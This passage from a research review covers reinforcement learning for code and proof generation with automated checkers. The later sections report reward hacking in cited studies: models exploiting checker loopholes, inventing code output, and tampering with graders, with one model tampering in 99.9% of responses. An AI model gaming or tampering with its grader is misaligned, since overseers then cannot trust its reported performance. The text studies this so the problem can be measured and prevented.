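The methods score about the same when they sample on the same schedule, but reinforcement learning scores much higher when only it gets new samples. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore come from keeping the training data current. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and amounts of data, and Chaudhry's three rounds of resampling closed only about 30% of the gap. None of the four studies tested filtering with constant resampling on code.

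### Expert iteration with a proof tool

In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) kept filtering but used a stricter checker. Their programs are in Rust, and the proof tool Verus accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets its specification on every allowed input, so it may reject a correct program. Wilf and colleagues chose filtering over GRPO because GRPO would make the model less likely to write correct programs that Verus rejects, but they did not compare the two methods.

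Their method adds new problems to expert iteration. In each round, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model writes ten programs per specification. The researchers keep at most one verified program per specification and fine-tune the original model on the programs they keep. Another model then writes new specifications, guided by examples labelled with how often the generator solved them.

They started from 274 specifications and tested the result on other problems:

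| Training | MBPP in Verus | HumanEval in Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Verified programs, original specifications only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Unchecked programs, with new specifications | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Verified programs, with new specifications | 25.3% | 16.2% |

Removing the check more than halved the score on both benchmarks. The generator trained on its own programs with and without a check, over five random seeds, which is close to the control that earlier self-training experiments lacked. The comparison is imperfect because the unchecked set also includes attempts at specifications that the generator never satisfied.

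Spreading the new specifications over more rounds also helped. With 1,000 of them in total, using five rounds instead of one raised the success rate on the starting set from 21.0% to 42.3%. Each round updated both the programs and the choice of problems, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

Wilf and colleagues found that expert iteration with a proof tool worked poorly on a small set of problems. When they trained a model on just the 78 MBPP specifications, it verified 3.8% of those same problems, while an earlier system that used prompting without training verified 6.5%. Adding new specifications raised the trained model's score to 36.8%.

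### When almost nothing passes

Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), reports the same difficulty with GRPO. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Dafny programs in a single attempt, with eight samples per problem. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for a program that compiled but did not verify, and 0 for anything else.

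On tasks derived from APPS, the run's average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, but many of the specifications were too weak to make this reliable evidence of success. One required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned zero passed. Others included a helper function that already computed the answer.

Tan then used Claude to rate the specifications and kept 1,149 tasks from a larger collection. On these, held-out reward started at 0.003, rose to 0.247 after 120 steps and fell to 0.097 by the end.

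The thesis reports the final average reward of 0.097 as a pass rate of 9.7%, but the reward includes credit for compiling. The average would be the same if 97% of the programs compiled and none verified. The peak average of 0.247 is more informative because it means that at least 16% of the programs verified, even if all of them compiled.

Tan attributes the poor result partly to groups in which all eight programs receive the same reward, which give GRPO no training signal. That explains slow learning better than the later decline. The reward on training problems also fell, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline either.

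A second run did better, using a 30-billion-parameter model that had four attempts at each task and received Dafny's error messages after every failure. The share of held-out tasks solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan had changed the model, the reward and the number of attempts together, so it is unclear what caused the improvement. Better repair was probably not the main cause, since 87 of the 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first attempt.

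### Credit for partial proofs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, kept GRPO and changed what it rewards. When Dafny rejects a program, it reports which *proof obligations* failed. An obligation is a single fact that the tool must prove, such as that an array index stays within bounds or that the result has a required property. Ma and colleagues turn this report into a score:

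```
score  =  weighted share of obligations proved
          + 2  if the whole program verifies without cheating
          − 1  if the model changed the specification
          − 3  if it assumed something it had to prove
```

Suppose a task has two required properties of the result (a category with weight 1) and four array accesses (a category with weight 0.5). A program that fails to prove one of the two properties but gets everything else right scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. A pass-or-fail reward would give it zero, the same as a program that doesn't compile. The researchers count the obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding trivial ones.

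The main experiments used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which could call the proof tool over up to 20 turns. On the tasks that required both a program and a proof, a second model tried to complete the proof of each submission. The researchers had trained this *proof specialist* on proofs alone and then stopped updating it. The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench problems that the main model solved:

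| Training | Program and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| GRPO, pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| GRPO, partial credit | 93.5% | 76.7% |

On the task of writing both, which looks harder, training with partial credit gained 27.4 points and training with a pass-or-fail reward gained 4.9. The two runs used the same algorithm, proof tool and number of training steps. The specialist accounts for a small part of the result, since the model trained with partial credit reached 88.7% without it. The amount of information the reward takes from the checker can evidently matter more than the choice between filtering and GRPO did in the mathematics experiments.

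Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to groups in which every attempt fails, where partial credit still ranks the attempts. But the untrained model solved about two-thirds of the problems on each task, and partial credit made a large difference on only one. A low average success rate therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the failures may be concentrated differently on the two tasks.

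Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters improved less, gaining between 8 and 13 points on the combined task. The researchers reported the checkpoint with the best held-out score from each run, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are. The models could use the proof tool at test time, both before and after training. The skill did carry over to Verus, a tool the 35-billion-parameter model had not trained on. Its score on HumanEval problems in Verus rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

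In a final experiment, the model had to fix issues in real Python projects. It submitted a patch and a separate, formally verified program that captured the required behaviour. The proof tool checked only that program. The project's own tests, which the model could not see, determined the reward for the patch. When training started from a model that had already trained on the formal task, the share of held-out issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without the proof specialist, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend during training. Ma and colleagues did not train a version on patches alone, so it is unclear whether learning to prove programs correct made the model better at fixing real ones.

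## Whether trained generators solve problems they could not solve before

A generator's single-attempt score can rise in two ways. Training can make the model repeat solutions that it already found occasionally, which researchers call *sharpening*, or lead it to solve problems that it never solved before, which they call *expansion*. (Sharpening has a looser meaning here than in the theorem by Huang and colleagues, which concerns a model's single most probable response.)

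To test whether training added new solutions or made existing ones more likely, researchers give the trained and untrained models the same large number of attempts and compare their pass@k. If the untrained model catches up, training made existing solutions more likely. If it stays behind, the trained model solves more problems within that number of attempts, though the untrained model might still catch up with more attempts.

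### How pass@1 can rise while pass@64 falls

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before training, the generator solves the easy one in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 5%. After training, it solves the easy one in 80% of attempts and the hard one in 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 40% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
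| 8 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 53% |

With 64 attempts, both versions are almost certain to solve the easy problem, so the result depends on the hard one. The chance of solving it at least once falls from 96% to 6%. In general, pass@k at large k mostly reflects the problems a model rarely solves, while improvements on easier problems can dominate pass@1.

Wu and colleagues proved that an idealised update with a perfect checker never lowers pass@k, but their proof covers only the problems used in training. Most of the measurements below use other problems, and training on one problem can make a model worse at another.

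### The evidence that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained by RLVR with their starting models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts, but the starting models usually solved more when allowed tens or hundreds.

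In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection:

| GRPO updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 updates produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) and lowered accuracy at 256 attempts (pass@256) by less than a point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The same paper's comparison of six training algorithms gave more mixed results than its conclusion suggests. On these test problems, three of the six trained models slightly beat the starting model at 256 attempts, and on MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six did.

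For code, Yue and colleagues tested two public models on LiveCodeBench and report the same crossing pattern. One was Code-R1, an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had trained further with GRPO on 12,000 programming problems. For a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the paper lists which ones each model solved at least once. The starting model solved 23, including four that Code-R1 did not solve, and Code-R1 solved 20, including one that the starting model did not. If each of those five problems had been equally likely to be solved by either model alone, a split at least this uneven would occur in three cases out of eight, so the list is weak evidence by itself.

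By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can supply new ways of reasoning, whereas current RLVR stays within what the starting model can already produce.

### Longer training and weaker starting points

In the strongest reply, *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning), Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) attribute the earlier results to training runs that were too short, and report that longer training increases the number of problems a model can solve. According to Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the ProRL recipe combines more training steps with a wide range of tasks and periodic resets of the KL penalty's reference model, a technique DeepSeek also used.

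The ProRL gains were largest on tasks where the starting model did badly. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found something similar after only 200 GRPO updates. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a set of 100 planning puzzles about moving boxes to their targets. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. When the training data also included some coding problems, that share reached 67%.

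In the same study, a Gemma model's pass@1 on BoxNet fell from 9.1% to 7.3% after training, but it solved more of the puzzles within 1,024 attempts, with pass@1024 rising from 16% to 30%. On one puzzle, it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. Cheng and colleagues compared one of its plans for that puzzle from before training with one from after. Both followed the required output format, but only the later plan delivered all the boxes, so formatting doesn't explain the improvement on that puzzle.

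On competition mathematics, the ProRL model shows the loss that Yue and colleagues described. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested it on 1,060 problems with 128 attempts each. The model started ahead of its base model and fell behind somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. The ProRL recipe can therefore lose solutions too, though this doesn't refute the claim about tasks where the starting model is weak.

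### How many of the crossovers are real

Yang also doubts much of the evidence for sharpening. Researchers compute pass@k for different values of k from the same samples, so a chance result at one value affects the results at nearby values, and two curves can cross by luck. Yang therefore accepts a crossover only if the trained model is significantly ahead at a small k and significantly behind at a larger one, with a margin of error that covers the whole curve. Yang applied this standard to nine public models, four of which Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. With common response-length limits, only one model met the standard, by a narrow margin, and none did after a correction for testing nine models.

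Length limits can also hide a real loss from training. Untrained reasoning models tend to write longer answers, and a response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong. In one comparison, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the base model's responses and 12.2% of those from DeepScaleR, the trained version. At that limit, the trained model stayed ahead at every k tested. At 16,000 tokens, the base model overtook it as k grew, but the crossover was not statistically significant. At 32,000 tokens, the crossover was significant.

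Verma offers a smaller piece of evidence, a Qwen3-14B run in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The run used mathematics problems, not code, and the test had only 30 of them, so the fall in pass@64 is the difference between 20 solved problems and 19. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand", and cancelled a longer run because of this. Verma also notes that 30 problems leave a wide margin of error and that the ProRL recipe remains untested in that setting. A difference of one problem is too small to support a general conclusion, though the absence of any newly solved problem fits the sharpening account.

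Yang's own controlled experiment provides much stronger evidence. Yang trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All four fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the starting model throughout. Yang also tested existing models. Two with 1.5 billion parameters, including the ProRL model, started ahead of their starting models but fell significantly behind as the number of attempts grew. Two with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss within 128 attempts.

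On average, training improved performance on hard problems, but the trained model's success rate fell to zero on 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. On those problems, it usually gave the same wrong answer each time. The effect of training on a particular problem is unpredictable. For example, the starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while the ProRL model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

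### Results on code point both ways

Cheng and colleagues give the most detailed results for code. They tested three versions of Qwen3-14B on 377 CodeContests problems, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. One version had no reinforcement learning, one was trained with it on 48,000 mathematics problems, and one was trained with it on those plus 5,000 coding problems.

| Attempts per problem | No reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Mathematics and code |
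|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7% | 25.8% | 31.6% |
| 16 | 42.7% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| 64 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| 256 | 57.9% | 58.8% | 56.1% |
| 1,024 | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |

Adding code to the training data gave the best single-attempt score and the worst score at 1,024 attempts. The untrained model solved 22 problems that this version never solved, and this version solved 12 that the untrained model never solved. If each of the 34 problems had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the net loss may be chance. Changes on individual problems are often too large to be chance. One problem requires summing the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The untrained model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training, every program timed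 out. One possible cause is that the training tests had only small inputs, so slow programs passed them too.

However, training raised the number of successful attempts at a problem about switching on lamps from 0 to 74 out of 1,024. The true success rate before training could have been above zero, but with 95% confidence it was below about 0.3%, compared with about 7% afterwards. This is a real gain, even if the untrained model would eventually have found a solution.

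Two models given the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model at ByteDance with GRPO on about 10,000 competition problems, using unit tests as the reward. The model's responses grew longer during training, and its accuracy on AetherCode, a set of 456 hard competition problems, rose linearly with the logarithm of average response length. Accuracy levelled off at about 33%, when responses averaged about 70,000 tokens. A trained model that beats its starting model with the same number of attempts may therefore score higher partly because its attempts are longer.

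The available figures for bug fixing in real projects stop at eight attempts. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tested a model on 270 issues from SWE-bench Verified that were not in its training data. GRPO with a reward for correct fixes, applied to a fine-tuned version of the model, raised pass@1 from 35.2% to 39.6% and pass@8 from 51.1% to 56.7%. Adding rewards for good tests raised them further, to 43.0% and 60.7%. The gain was larger at eight attempts than at one, whereas sharpening alone would usually produce the opposite. But on 731 issues from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the full method's gain was smaller at eight attempts (3.2 points) than at one (4.5 points). Most of the crossovers described above occurred at more than eight attempts, so neither result rules out a crossover.

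### Expansion in writing specifications

The clearest case of training expanding the set of problems a model can solve comes from a related task. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate programming problems from plain English into formal specifications in the proof language Lean. The model also writes a version of the specification that can be run on test cases, so tests can contribute to the reward.

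The researchers first fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on accepted examples, then applied reinforcement learning with partial credit for outputs that passed some of the checks. They tested both stages on 300 problems:

| Result within 256 attempts | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved by both models | 256 |
| Solved only after reinforcement learning | 33 |
| Solved only by the fine-tuned starting model | 1 |
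| Solved by neither | 10 |

The trained model solved 96.3% of the problems, and its starting model solved 85.7%. With eight attempts, the trained model already solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256. The trained model's responses were also about half as long, so extra computation can't explain its advantage.

However, the starting model still gained 2.7 points when the number of attempts doubled from 128 to 256, and the gap between the models narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points. Some of that gap might disappear with thousands of attempts.

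Fine-tuning had damaged some of the original Qwen model's other abilities, so some of the 33 newly solved specifications may depend on abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. Its score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, fell from 92.5% to 79.0% after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 89.3%. The original model solved only 14.3% of the problems in the required format with four attempts, and Wang, Yuan and colleagues did not include it in the comparison at 256 attempts.

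As in the other cases of expansion, AuXSpec's starting model had plenty of room to improve, since it solved only 18.7% of the problems on a single attempt. The partial credit probably helped too. In 37% of the groups of specifications that the 27-billion-parameter model wrote during training, no attempt passed every check, but in most of these groups the attempts still earned different amounts of partial credit.

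### Lucky passes

A weak test suite is more likely to accept a wrong program when the model makes many attempts. If the tests accept 1% of wrong programs, a model that never writes a correct one still has a 92% chance of at least one pass in 256 attempts. If they accept 0.1%, the chance is 23%. This calculation assumes independent errors, and the chance is lower for a model that keeps writing the same wrong program.

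Yue and colleagues consider pass@k reliable for code because guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. That is true of random guesses, but models write plausible programs with small errors, and these can pass. For example, the ChatGPT program that returned unsorted lists passed HumanEval's original tests.

Weak tests can bias the comparison in either direction. An untrained model often writes a greater variety of wrong programs, so it may pass by luck more often at large k, which would make training look like sharpening. A trained model may have learned to make the kinds of mistakes that its tests miss, which would look like expansion. In AuXSpec, two authors reviewed 100 specifications that the checks had accepted and confirmed 90. With ten errors in 100, lucky passes probably don't explain the whole 33-to-1 split, but they could explain some of it, because pass@256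 needs only one accepted attempt per problem.

### When a rare solution becomes reliable

Suppose the untrained model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the trained model solves it half the time. With 256 attempts, the untrained model has a 2.5% chance of solving it, so a researcher would probably record a new capability. With 100,000 attempts, it would almost certainly solve it, and the same change would count as sharpening. No number of attempts, k, is the correct one, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts.

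For a programmer who asks for one program, it hardly matters whether training adds new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely, which is called sharpening. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is useless without a checker to find it, so raising its frequency to 50% creates a new capability in practice. Sharpening matters more to a developer who can run thousands of attempts through a good test suite, because a model with a better pass@1 may solve fewer problems across all those attempts. It can also limit further training, since a solution that no longer appears in the model's samples can't earn a reward.

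It is also unclear whether a new ability requires a new method or only a new use of a known one. The untrained Qwen3-14B compared all pairs of positions in each of 16 attempts at one LiveCodeBench problem, while the version that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics used binary search, a faster method, in 11 of 16. Across 240 questions, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that the untrained model did not use in 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the untrained model could not use a method, since a method it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such sets of attempts. The untrained model also used binary search on other problems. Training may have changed only when the model uses a method it already knew, and Cheng and colleagues prove that such a change alone can raise or lower the number of problems solved within a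 fixed number of attempts.

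## Experiments that weaken or strengthen the checker during reinforcement learning

Weak training tests may explain why one generator described above stopped solving a problem it had often solved before. Researchers can study this kind of harm directly by adding errors to a reliable checker or repairing a weak one, training copies of the same model with each version, and scoring all the copies with the better checker. In these experiments, generators tolerated a surprising amount of random error, but errors they could learn to trigger sometimes ruined training even when those errors were much rarer.

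### Random errors on Python problems

Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that GRPO improves a generator when J is positive and harms it when J is negative. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped some test verdicts at random. They trained five models per setting, without a KL penalty, and used the correct verdicts to measure single-attempt accuracy on 594 other problems.

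| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The untrained model scored 12.8%, so the direction of change matched the sign of J. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly large for a checker only slightly worse than a coin flip. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing models wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and counted as wrong, and that this pushed J down further.

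These experiments do not test the slogan "rate, not fate", because every run stopped after two passes through the problems. By then, the models trained at a J of 0.3 had gained 1.8 to 3.2 points, compared with 8.0 for the model trained with a perfect checker. Longer training might close that gap, but a developer with a fixed budget would end up with a worse model with the weaker checker.

The two runs at a J of 0.3 also suggest that accepting wrong programs does more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for the late stage of training, but that formula favours the lenient checker, which never rejects a correct program and whose run scored lower. The early stage fits the result better. At a pass rate of 12.8%, their equation predicts that training is about 2.3 times as fast with the strict checker as with the lenient one, and the observed gain was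 about 1.8 times as large.

### Flipping whole groups or single verdicts

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated more noise when the noise was of a milder kind. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse every test result for all 16 sampled programs. They ran three to six seeds per setting and evaluated the models on 90 other problems.

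With correct results, the trained models passed 89.0% of the tests on average. Flipping up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one point, and flipping 30% lowered it by two. The best score of a run fell by an average of eight points at 40% and thirty points at 50%. These estimates are imprecise. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

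Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens 20% of the time, the average update before clipping still points in the right direction, at 80% − 20% = 60% of its correct size. Flipping programs separately lowered scores more at the same error rate. With 10% noise, the best scores averaged 89.1% when whole groups were flipped, 86.4% when programs were flipped separately and 85.4% when test results were flipped separately, compared with 90.0% without noise.

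One likely reason is that when all 16 programs are correct, flipping the verdicts for the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so GRPO makes no update. If each program instead has an independent 10% chance of a wrong verdict, at least one is rejected in 81% of such groups. When exactly one is rejected, it receives an advantage of about −3.8. These mistaken updates cancel out on average, but they add noise and become more common as the generator improves.

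Tolerance also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped. The model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

A developer who knows a checker's error rates can adjust the training updates to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two such corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* and reported better results with both artificial and real errors. Gupta and Joshi put the gain with real checkers at 1.2 to 2.8 points. They add that one correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, and that nobody has tested either correction on exploitable errors.

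### Training on random rewards

Random verdicts have a J of zero, so training on them shows how much of a gain doesn't depend on the checker being right. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, random verdicts raised the score by 0.6 points and correct ones by 8.0, so the checker's correct verdicts caused nearly all of the improvement for that model and those Python problems.

The results were very different in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards*, in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards therefore produced almost three-quarters of the checker's apparent benefit. But Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition.

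Researchers disagree about the cause:

- Clipping may treat increases and decreases in probability unequally, so that even random rewards strengthen habits the model already has. For this model, one such habit is reasoning in the form of code.
- The model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
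- The effect may depend on how strong the model is. Critics of the clipping explanation calculate that the bias is too small to matter, and they found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

Whichever is right, a higher score after training with a checker doesn't show that the generator learned from its verdicts. A convincing study also needs a run with random rewards, preferably on more than one model family and on problems published after the models' training data. This matters across the field because 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Random rewards don't help every Qwen model, though, since they made the Qwen3 model in Chaudhry's counting experiment worse.

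### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A generator can't learn to cause a random error, because no property of its output makes the error more likely. The errors of real checkers are less random. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the test runs with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted the results, the share of tests passed peaked at 70.4% and then fell, while the reward from that model kept rising. This was a single run, and it doesn't show which errors were responsible.

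Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated the effect by designing the errors themselves. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which software can calculate the exact answer. The task is much simpler than writing code, but it let them track true accuracy throughout training. The scores below are for single attempts after training:

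| Error built into the checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
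| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain programming term | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting a common format only delayed learning, because the models stopped using it. This was true even when the checker rejected every answer in English. Almost nothing passed at first, but the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

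The false positives had lasting effects. When near misses counted as correct, almost every response earned the reward after about 50 updates. Few groups then contained both rewarded and unrewarded responses, so the models had little to learn from and accuracy levelled off. Rewarding the polite opening had a similar result, since a model could use it and still do the sum properly. Rewarding the programming term led the models to write code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic they had been getting right.

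### Why the error rate is a poor guide

Egashira and colleagues explain these outcomes with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They take all the responses that contain the trigger, work out the advantage each would have received from a perfect checker, and average the results. A positive number means that responses with the trigger are better than the others in their group. They then trained about 60 models, each with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

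| Share of responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that tends to appear with good work spreads and causes a plateau. One that tends to appear with bad work either disappears or becomes dominant, depending on how common it is at the start. The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the rarer one faded as the model learned to add, while the more common one destroyed the model's ability to add.

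In the run that ended at 2%, the checker initially accepted every correct answer and about 14% of the wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.86. Rad and colleagues' models still improved at a J of 0.3 when the errors were random. A developer who compared these checkers only by their J before training would have chosen the wrong one.

Removing some false positives can make the trained model worse. Egashira and colleagues changed the near-miss rule so that it accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the models did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the new rule trained them to over- or underestimate.

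How reliably an error is rewarded also matters. When the programming term earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit it at all. An error is therefore most dangerous when the model already triggers it fairly often, when triggering it nearly always earns a reward, and when the same behaviour works on many problems, so that what the model learns on one spreads to the others.

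When one update in ten used a perfect checker, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required a perfect checker for half of the updates. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Leaky tests on MBPP

Ordinary mistakes in a test suite don't usually work this way, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is useless for the next. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such mistakes affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, setting the main comparison and the criterion for judging it before collecting the results.

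Zhang trained a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP problems, using GRPO and five seeds. One version received its reward from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from a separate set of about 105 per problem. Zhang then scored both versions on 292 held-out problems from MBPP and HumanEval+, using the larger kind of test suite.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the larger set, but the models' held-out scores differed by only 0.20 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss in held-out score was 0.75 points, half the preregistered limit of 1.5. However, both models had improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and less on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the gain.

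About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the larger test set. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these failures and judged 48% of the programs to be wrong. The others included correct programs that the larger set wrongly rejected and programs that failed only on invalid inputs. Roughly 7% of the rewards therefore went to wrong code.

Zhang found no sign that the model learned to seek out these rewards. The share of false positives was the same at the start and end of training, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Runs of 800 updates with two other small models showed no growth either, though the test could easily have missed a moderate increase for one of them.

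Sixteen samples per problem from the untrained model were enough to predict where the errors would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between the predicted and actual shares of false positives. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the errors.

### Graders that the model can alter, and faults in distillation data

The risk is greater when a model can change the software that grades it, because one successful way of tampering can then work on every problem. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) built *Countdown-Code* to study this. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of eight models learned to tamper with the grader during reinforcement learning, and their true performance stopped improving.

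In another experiment, six models were first trained on a teacher's solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to tamper within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two out of six is hardly more than two out of eight, so this is weak evidence that the faulty examples made tampering more common. There is better evidence that the outcome was worse.

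The checker had accepted those examples, so selecting training data by its results would have kept them. Selecting by true success instead removed the inherited behaviour. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify a fault even when it is too rare to affect the model's score after fine-tuning.

A low rate of tampering early in training doesn't prove that a grader is safe. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a Phi-4-mini model's first attempts at tampering failed and it went back to solving problems honestly, but later attempts succeeded. By the end, the model was tampering in 99.9% of its responses and truly solved 1.2% of the problems.

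### Making tests harder

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the checker before training begins. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, use the mistakes of real programs to decide which tests to add:

1. Eight open models each write eight programs for a problem, and the researchers run all 64 on the current tests.
2. They select five programs for a language model to study. Some selections combine the best programs with ones that fail in different ways, and others contain programs that the current tests can hardly tell apart.
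3. The language model writes new tests that target errors the old ones missed or that separate the similar programs.
4. The researchers drop tests that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, since these are probably faulty, and limit the number of tests that give identical results.

After three rounds, the average problem had 35 tests instead of 11, and the share of sampled programs that passed had fallen from 43.8% to 31.2%. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that faulty tests would also lower that share. Their 10% rule guards against faulty tests, but it can also remove valid ones on the hardest problems. If only six of the 64 programs are correct, the rule removes any valid test that only those six pass.

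Training Qwen3-4B on about 22,000 of these problems raised its average score on four coding benchmarks by 4.2 points. This compares the model before and after training, so the gain includes any improvement that further training on other code would also have produced. Ruan and colleagues also report that models trained with tests from later rounds did better, which is more direct evidence that the tests themselves helped.

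### Repairing tests for software projects

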